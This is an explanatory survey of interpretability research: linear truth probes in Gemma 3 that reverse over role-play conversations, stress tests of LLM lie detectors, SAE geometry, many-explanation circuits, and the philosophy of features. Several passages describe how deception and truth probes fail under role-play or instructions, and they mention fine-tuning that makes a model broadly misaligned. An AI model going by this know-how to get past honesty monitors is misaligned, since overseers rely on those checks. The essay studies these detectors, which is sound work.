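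Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder:

xₜ = Dpₜ + Dnₜ.

Here D is the dictionary, pₜ contains the feature strengths inferred from earlier tokens, and nₜ contains those the current token adds. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed the vectors about as well as ordinary SAEs. On stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events, while SAE features mostly grouped tokens by word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part reflected the correct reading, unlike the SAE features, which reflected the misleading one.

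The assumption that features are independent is separate from the assumption that their meanings are constant. Temporal Feature Analysis still uses the same dictionary at every position, so it can track a feature's strength through a text but doesn't allow for changes in what a direction means. An analyst assumes constant meaning when they give a unit or a probe one label for the whole text.

### A conversation that reverses a probe

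Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They prepared sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some were generic questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", or about the model's identity. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

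The researchers supplied both answers to each question in turn and recorded the activation vector at the token "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model represents a true and a false answer, whichever one it would have given itself. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise the results for a set of questions, they computed

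margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so the margin can't go negative just because a conversation lowers every score.

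A simple prompt reversed the first version of the probe. The user announced that it was "opposite day", and the model's scripted replies included two false answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. In this context, the probe ranked false answers to new science questions above true ones. It may have learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were factually true, and used it for the main experiments.

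They then inserted two existing conversations into the model's context as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

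The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy shows:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

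A conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results, so the reversal didn't depend on replaying another model's words. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues also extended the chakra conversation with a final turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin substantially back towards the true answers, but not above chance.

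Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations had. The margin hardly moved after a user asked for science fiction about a civilisation inside the sun and the model's scripted reply supplied it. It shifted somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name.

The reversal also seemed to depend on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B showed a reversal on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation, so the main experiment couldn't be run on it. The evidence for reversals in conversation therefore comes from one family of models and a few scripts. The question sets may also be small, since the accuracy figures for the consciousness questions would fit a set of only 22.

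### Three readings of the reversal

The direction may have changed its meaning, encoding factuality before the conversation and something else afterwards. Alternatively, the probe may never have measured factuality, only something that usually accompanies it. Lampinen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the model's representations adapt to the character it is playing and reflect what that character would assert.

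The role-play reading is compatible with a direction whose meaning never changes. The direction may always encode what the current speaker believes. In an empty context, the speaker is the default assistant, whose views mostly agree with the facts, so the direction looks like factuality. After the chakra conversation, the speaker has different views. On this account, the probe measured the speaker's position rather than factuality. The opposite-day control can't rule this out, because someone who gives false answers on opposite day still knows the true ones.

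The main evidence for the role-play reading is that the margin changed with the speaker when two copies argued, and that stories, which don't commit the model to a position, had only a weak effect. But a probe for the model's likely answer would show much the same pattern in the conversations. In the accuracy table, the model's answers about general facts stayed correct while its answers about the topic became mostly wrong.

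von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested such alternatives directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked three models, including Gemma 3 27B, to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. In their strictest test, they put both the true and the false answer to a question under the same character's instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the instructions. Many of eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception failed.

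To find out what the probes tracked instead, they built three data sets in which truth conflicts with another property:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the false answer becomes more probable.
- For the character's belief, the instructions state that a character privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but might not say so.
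- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and also separated true from false answers during role-play. A model playing a flat-earther can therefore still linearly encode that the Earth is round. This strengthens the case that probes reverse because they measure the wrong thing. However, von Klinski and colleagues set up their characters with short instructions, not long conversations.

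Other evidence suggests that role-play can leave a model's representation of the facts largely intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. They used a truth probe to score false claims that people believed at the time, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning on answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Instructions to play the figure also had little effect.

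The characters still had some effect, because the probe consistently scored these claims as less false than other false claims on the same topics. A different kind of fine-tuning, which makes a model broadly misaligned, raised the probe's scores for false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, where the model may represent the user's view instead of its character's, but the results changed little when they moved the statements to the model's own turn. Their findings suggest that playing a role isn't enough to reverse every truth probe, so the difference from the Gemma results may be due to the probe, the model or the length of the conversation.

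Interventions provide the best evidence that a direction's function changes. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another probe at the token before the answer and pushed the activation vector along the probe's direction. In an empty context, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation, it had the same effect as in an empty context. This direction came from a different token than the factuality probe, so the result doesn't directly explain that probe's reversal. A direction's effect can also depend on context even if its meaning doesn't, as in the England example.

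### An experiment to separate them

A first step would be to apply the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues to the chakra conversation, since both studies used Gemma 3 27B. If the probe still ranked true answers above false ones, the model would still encode the facts, and the original probe must have measured something else. If the new probe's ranking also reversed, the three properties it is robust to would be less likely to explain the reversal.

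A fuller experiment would use several hundred conversations on different topics. The analyst would label each possible answer in four ways: whether it is true, whether the current speaker would assert it, whether it follows the instructions, and how much probability the model assigns to it. The conversations would need to include every combination of labels often enough that no label predicts another. Using half of the conversations, the analyst would fit one probe per label before the conversation and another after it, then test these probes on the other half.

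| Reading | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The direction changed its meaning | The original probe follows truth before the conversation and another label afterwards, and a truth probe fitted afterwards finds a different direction |
| The probe never measured factuality | The original probe follows instructions or probability at both times, and a truth probe fitted beforehand still works afterwards |
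| The model represents what the character would assert | The original probe follows the speaker's position at both times and switches whenever the speaker does |

With about twenty questions and thousands of numbers in each activation vector, a new probe could separate the answers under almost any labelling, so only its performance on conversations about new topics would count as evidence. The analyst would also have to check whether the model uses the directions. For example, after the chakra conversation, the analyst could shift the vector along the direction for truth or the direction for the speaker's position, then ask for medical advice that depends on whether chakras can heal.

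## Whether features exist apart from a way of analysing the network

The three readings of the chakra conversation disagree about what a probe's direction encodes, but all of them take for granted that there is a fact to disagree about. Some researchers doubt even this. Their doubts amount to three different theses, each stronger than the last:

1. Dependence: which features an analyst reports depends on the analyst's choices, such as the method, the dictionary size and the text.
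2. Underdetermination: several incompatible descriptions of a network's features can meet the same standards equally well.
3. No further fact: nothing about the network makes one of these descriptions true and the others false, so "this network has a tennis feature" can be true only relative to a way of analysing it.

Most of the evidence so far, including Leask and colleagues' case against canonical units, supports perspective-dependence, but the third thesis does not follow from this.

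### Dependence on choices is compatible with one true answer

The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where the researcher chooses the true features in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built vectors of 100 numbers, each combining an average of 20 out of 3,200 known directions. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these vectors, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types between 7% and 9%, almost all of them frequent features. Yet all four types explained about 71% of the variance.

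An analyst who had only the four dictionaries would see different sets of features and nearly identical reconstructions. Yet the true features were the same each time and could in principle be identified. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, and a vector with 20 active features has only one description that sparse in these directions. The third thesis was therefore false here, even though the features found depended completely on the dictionary.

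Underdetermination alone doesn't establish the third thesis either, because two descriptions that are equally good by today's standards may not be equally good by a better standard.

### The geometry that each type of SAE assumes

The choice of SAE matters because each type can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derive this from a unit's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the unit is active. For a unit to respond to only one concept, its receptive field must contain that concept's vectors and exclude all others. The shapes that an SAE's receptive fields can take therefore limit which concepts it can isolate.

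A ReLU unit is active if w·h + c > 0, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. In a TopK SAE, each unit's boundary depends on how strongly the other units respond, and its receptive field is roughly a cone with its tip at the origin. TopK also uses k units for every input, as if every concept needed the same number of dimensions.

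Suppose that the activation vectors for "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie along one line, at 0, 1 and 3. No ReLU unit in an SAE can respond to "warm" alone, because everything on one side of a cutoff activates it, and any side that contains 1 also contains 0 or 3. A TopK SAE with zero offsets can't separate "warm" from "hot", because tripling a vector triples every score and leaves the same units with the highest scores. Both types can still reconstruct all three vectors perfectly with a single unit of varying strength, so the reconstruction loss doesn't reveal this limitation. Whether it counts as a failure is open to dispute, since someone who regards temperature as one graded feature would say that the SAE got it right.

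To handle such cases, Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE, which scores each unit by the distance from the activation vector h to a reference point wᵢ:

sᵢ = −λ‖h − wᵢ‖².

SpaDE then replaces the scores with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. This sets the strengths of distant units to zero and lets the number of active units vary with the input. A unit for "warm" could sit at 1 and be inactive for inputs at 0 and 3.

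| Type | Where a unit is active | Concepts it suits | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest | Those that need a curved boundary |
| TopK | Cones around the origin | Those at distinct angles, with equal dimension | Those with more dimensions than k |
| SpaDE | Near a reference point | Those far apart in distance | Those that overlap in distance |

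The experiments mostly support this. On two-dimensional data, units of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and at most 0.5 for one that it couldn't. SpaDE reached 1 for both, and TopK did rather poorly on both. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other types used more units for the larger clusters. On the image network DINOv2, some SpaDE units perfectly identified a class of photographs, such as gas pumps.

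SpaDE's success on the artificial concepts is unsurprising, because they were separate, mutually exclusive clusters, as SpaDE assumes. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is the best SAE, and they warn that it can split concepts too finely. Their conclusion that different types of SAE aren't interchangeable is strong evidence for dependence. It doesn't support the third thesis, however, because a method can only miss a concept that exists.

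The case is harder when two descriptions both succeed. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish describing a shape by directions from describing it by points. An SAE can represent the weekday circle by a few directions that span it, or by points close enough together that linking neighbours recovers the circle's shape. Both descriptions are complete, but they differ in how many units there are and what each one stands for.

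### One small network with thousands of explanations

Rival descriptions establish underdetermination only if they are equally good by a single standard. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

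They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons feeding into it. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could carry out the steps. They tested this causally, by replacing the activations assigned to a step with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

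One neuron's activity can be consistent with several readings. Suppose a neuron computes 2a + b from binary inputs a and b, so that its value is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four possible inputs. An analyst who counts values above 0.5 as "on" will call it an OR gate. With a cutoff of 1.5 it copies a, and with 2.5 it is an AND gate.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of causal assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one causal assignment. Preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

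These results show that explanations of small networks are underdetermined by the standards that Méloux and colleagues applied, but it is unclear how far the results extend. XOR has only four inputs (apart from added noise), which gives few opportunities to tell explanations apart, and a part of a network that works in isolation isn't necessarily the part that the whole network relies on. The only test on more complex data used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

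### Plausible features in random networks

The usual standards for SAE features are weaker than these causal tests. One standard is that a feature should have a clear label. To test this, a language model writes a description of the feature from texts that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict which highlighted words really activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to SAEs for copies of those models with random weights.

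The trained and random models scored about the same in many settings, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Finding a good label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature came from training.

The features of the random networks still reflected something real about the activations, because even a random network gives each word a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks mostly responded to one or a few distinct words. In the trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if those layers encode more abstract properties. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that far fewer features recur across seeds in a random GPT-2 than in a trained one. When one test doesn't distinguish trained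 networks from random ones, researchers have reason to use other tests, some of which do.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they trained some SAEs with the encoder or decoder frozen at its random starting weights, and others whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), recognising chosen properties (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

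However, a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction. The restricted units may therefore have picked up real features, mixed with a large random component. Even so, the results mean that very different dictionaries can pass the standard tests equally well.

### The argument from many decompositions

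These findings suggest an argument for the third thesis:

1. Several decompositions of a network into features fit it equally well.
2. Nothing in the network selects one of them.
3. If nothing in the network selects a decomposition, its features are relative to the analyst.

These premises imply that features are relative to the analyst, but there is a serious objection to each of them.

A realist can appeal to sparsity against the first premise. Under the assumptions of Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1, only one dictionary of the right size describes every vector exactly with so few active features. The TopK result on artificial data suggests that a strict limit on active units can sometimes find that dictionary in practice. But the theorem only rules out other sparse linear dictionaries, not descriptions by curved shapes or algorithms. The realist can answer that sparsity is more than a matter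 of taste, because most collections of vectors, such as random noise, have no sparse exact description of a manageable size. If a network's vectors do have one, that is a fact about the network, but it remains uncertain whether they do.

The second premise overlooks what the rest of the network does with the activations. Take the neuron that computes 2a + b, and suppose that three neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(h), ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(h − 2) from its value h. The output

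ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2)

is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is XOR. If the neuron were only an OR gate, changing h from 1 to 3 should make no difference, because OR is "on" in both cases. In fact, the output changes from 1 to 0. Changing h from 2 to 3 rules out "copies a" in the same way, and changing it from 0 to 1 rules out AND. The interventions reject all three readings and leave a variable with four values.

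An SAE is trained on a layer's activations without intervening on the network. If two networks produced identical vectors at that layer but used them differently afterwards, the same training run would give both the same dictionary. A dictionary therefore describes features of the activations, and further work is needed to show that these are also features of the model, meaning variables that later layers use.

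Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, addressed this by calculating from the model's weights alone, without texts, which input words each SAE unit responds to and which output words it makes more likely. They flagged units whose words formed a coherent group. They then removed flagged units from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the effect of each removal with that of removing an unflagged unit whose contribution was the same size. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer, removing the flagged unit had the larger effect on the output word predicted from its weights.

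In Llama, coherent groups of input words appeared mostly in early layers and coherent groups of output words mostly in later ones. Knowing what activates a unit therefore may not explain what the unit does. Only about a quarter of the units in Gemma 2 had a coherent group of output words. Others may have effects that a list of words would not show, such as directing the model's attention to an earlier part of the text.

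Causal tests rule out some explanations but can leave more than one, as with the 159 perfect assignments in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify leaving out any component. It isn't known whether these tests would leave only one explanation.

The third premise is the weakest. Even if nothing determines which description is the right one, there can be facts that every adequate description has to preserve. Surveyors can measure longitude from Greenwich or from Paris, and nothing on the ground determines which they should use. London's longitude depends on that choice, but its distance from Paris doesn't. Liu and Deng's results contain a small example. The share of units they flagged depends on cutoffs they set by inspection, but the way this share changes from layer to layer hardly does.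 When they moved the cutoffs moderately in either direction, the profiles across layers had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 with the originals.

The network's computation also limits which descriptions an analyst can choose. For example, a ReLU after a hidden layer rules out most rotations of that layer.

This reply leaves a problem for the realist, because individual features may depend on the chosen description, as longitudes depend on the choice of prime meridian. If some permitted redescription replaces the "tennis" unit with a blend, then whether tennis has its own unit depends on the description, even if the plane containing the blend does not. The argument therefore does not prove the third thesis in general, but it may succeed for particular claims.

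### Positions in the debate

The strong feature hypothesis would be the hardest position to defend if features depended on how the network is analysed. On this view, every variable that a network computes with is a direction in activation space, each direction has one meaning that people can understand, and a long enough list of these directions would describe the network completely. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks encode many properties along directions, but this doesn't imply that they encode everything this way.

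It is also unclear what belongs on a complete list of features. For example, "greyhound" could be a separate concept from "dog" or only a kind of dog. Some variables may have no counterpart in the input or output, like a counter that tracks how often a program has repeated a step. Someone who holds that features exist independently of the analysis can accept both points by no longer requiring every direction to have a clear meaning.

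The strong hypothesis, that features account for everything a network represents, is hard to reconcile with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation, where a system behaves as if it followed a rule that it doesn't store anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of continuations. An analyst can find the variable that records the chosen move, but there may be no variable that records the reason for it. This matters for safety because researchers need the strong hypothesis to be true if they want to show that a model has no dangerous goal by checking a complete list of its features. To find one dangerous feature, they need only the weaker claim that features account for some of what the network represents.

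Another response is that arguments about whether features are "real" often mix different meanings of "feature". The word can refer to a record of a single input, a class of inputs that the network treats alike, or a variable in the algorithm that the network carries out. If a network has memorised celebrities' birthdays, one record per person is the right description. Classes of inputs let researchers check one example of each kind instead of every possible input, as programmers do with test cases. On this view, researchers should ask what the network computes and choose the units that describe it best, without expecting one kind of unit to suit every purpose.

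Features may also depend on which parts of the world the training data covers. Huh and colleagues propose in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that capable networks develop similar representations because they all model the same reality. But these networks learn mostly from photographs and texts that people made, about things that interest people and at a human scale. This shared human perspective could explain the similarity even if there is no single correct list of the world's features.

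Physics gives this caution some support. Temperature is a useful summary for both a gas of molecules and a gas of photons, although its microscopic basis differs between them. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas, physicists have to decide how finely to divide its possible states. A network trained only on data about galaxies or protein folding might form categories that have no counterpart in ordinary language. These examples are a good reason not to treat agreement between networks as proof that they have found nature's own categories. They don't support the third thesis, however, because it may still be a fact that a network has a tennis feature even if human interests explain why it has one.

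Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more realist account. They argue that a network which generalises to new data contains structure, meaning that a shorter description can generate its behaviour. The ideal explanation of the network, which they call its ur-explanation, describes this behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned, and they argue that it is unique. An actual explanation is faithful if the values it gives for each layer, not just for the output, closely match the network's activations on a given distribution of data.

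This standard excludes any explanation that reaches the right answers by different steps from the network's. But it doesn't alone settle which features a layer has, because two dictionaries that both reconstruct the layer's activation vectors exactly will match it equally well. A realist needs another criterion to choose between them, such as which description is shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also don't assume that features are directions. They treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, so there could be a unique correct explanation that nobody can follow.

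Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a position between realism and relativism. He proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Such a description can contain errors and still be useful for prediction. Two people may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and both patterns can be real without any deeper fact that makes one of them the right one.

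Applied to features, this view accepts underdetermination but doesn't make features inventions of the analyst. A dictionary fitted to pure noise would fail the test because it wouldn't shorten the description of new vectors. The one-word units of a random network would count as patterns in its activations, but they would predict nothing about what a trained network does. The main difficulty is that an analyst still has to decide what the description should cover. The shortest description of a layer's activations may differ from the shortest description of how the output responds to interventions.

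### A network that adds on a clock face

We can test the three theses on a task whose solution researchers understand unusually well. The network adds two hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) examined a small transformer trained on a larger version of this task and found that it represents numbers by sines and cosines, which place them around circles. In a simplified version with one circle, the activation vector for hour n is (cos 30n°, sin 30n°).

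An analyst can describe this layer with two perpendicular directions, one for the cosine of the hour's angle and one for the sine. An SAE might instead return twelve directions, one for each hour. The analyst can also describe the layer as having one two-dimensional feature, a circle on which each hour has a position. Another option is to describe the layer as an algorithm that turns the hours into angles, adds the angles and reads off the result. For 9 and 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

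To add two angles α and β, the network could use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and a similar one for the sine. This requires multiplication. The 2023 study checked every possible input and argued that the network's middle step is well explained as multiplying sines and cosines, but it didn't explain how ordinary neurons could do that. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) later found that the step approximates an integral.

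The idea works as follows in the simplified version. Each neuron has a preferred angle φ and computes ReLU(cos(α − φ) + cos(β − φ)). The next layer weights each neuron by cos 2φ and adds them up. With enough neurons, spread evenly around the circle, the sum approaches

∫ ReLU(cos(α − φ) + cos(β − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (4/3) |cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β).

This contains the cosine of the summed angles, as required, but also an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two hours are. The sums 7 + 7, 9 + 5 and 10 + 4 all come to 2 o'clock, but the signal for 9 + 5 is half as strong as the signal for 7 + 7. For 10 + 4 the signal vanishes because the hours are opposite each other, so the network would need more circles with different spacing to get the answer. Exact multiplication would give all three sums the same signal strength.

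"Multiplies" and "approximates an integral" are therefore rival claims, and a measurement can decide between them. The two directions, the circle and the addition of angles aren't rivals in this sense. Each can be true of the same network, provided that they agree on the following points:

- the answer to each of the 144 possible sums;
- the spacing of the hours, with 12 as close to 1 as 1 is to 2;
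- the effect of interventions, so that turning the vector for 9 by 30 degrees changes the answer to 9 + 5 from 2 to 3;
- the strength of the signal for each pair of hours.

A table of all 144 answers would satisfy only the first of these requirements. It is also a poor compression, since it takes about 516 bits to store. The space saved by using a rule instead grows quickly with the size of the clock.

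Dependence clearly holds here, because an analyst can report two features, twelve or one. Underdetermination also holds for the number of features, as long as the descriptions make the same predictions. The third thesis is plausible too, but only for that number. The spacing of the hours and the effects of interventions are facts about the network that don't depend on the description.

Even the number of features can become a factual question if someone who reports twelve features means that the network has twelve separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Gupta and colleagues concluded this kind of thing about the days of the week, and their test would work here too. If turning the vector for 9 gradually towards 10 changed the scores for 2 and 3 smoothly, the circle would be the better description, while an abrupt switch would favour the twelve states.
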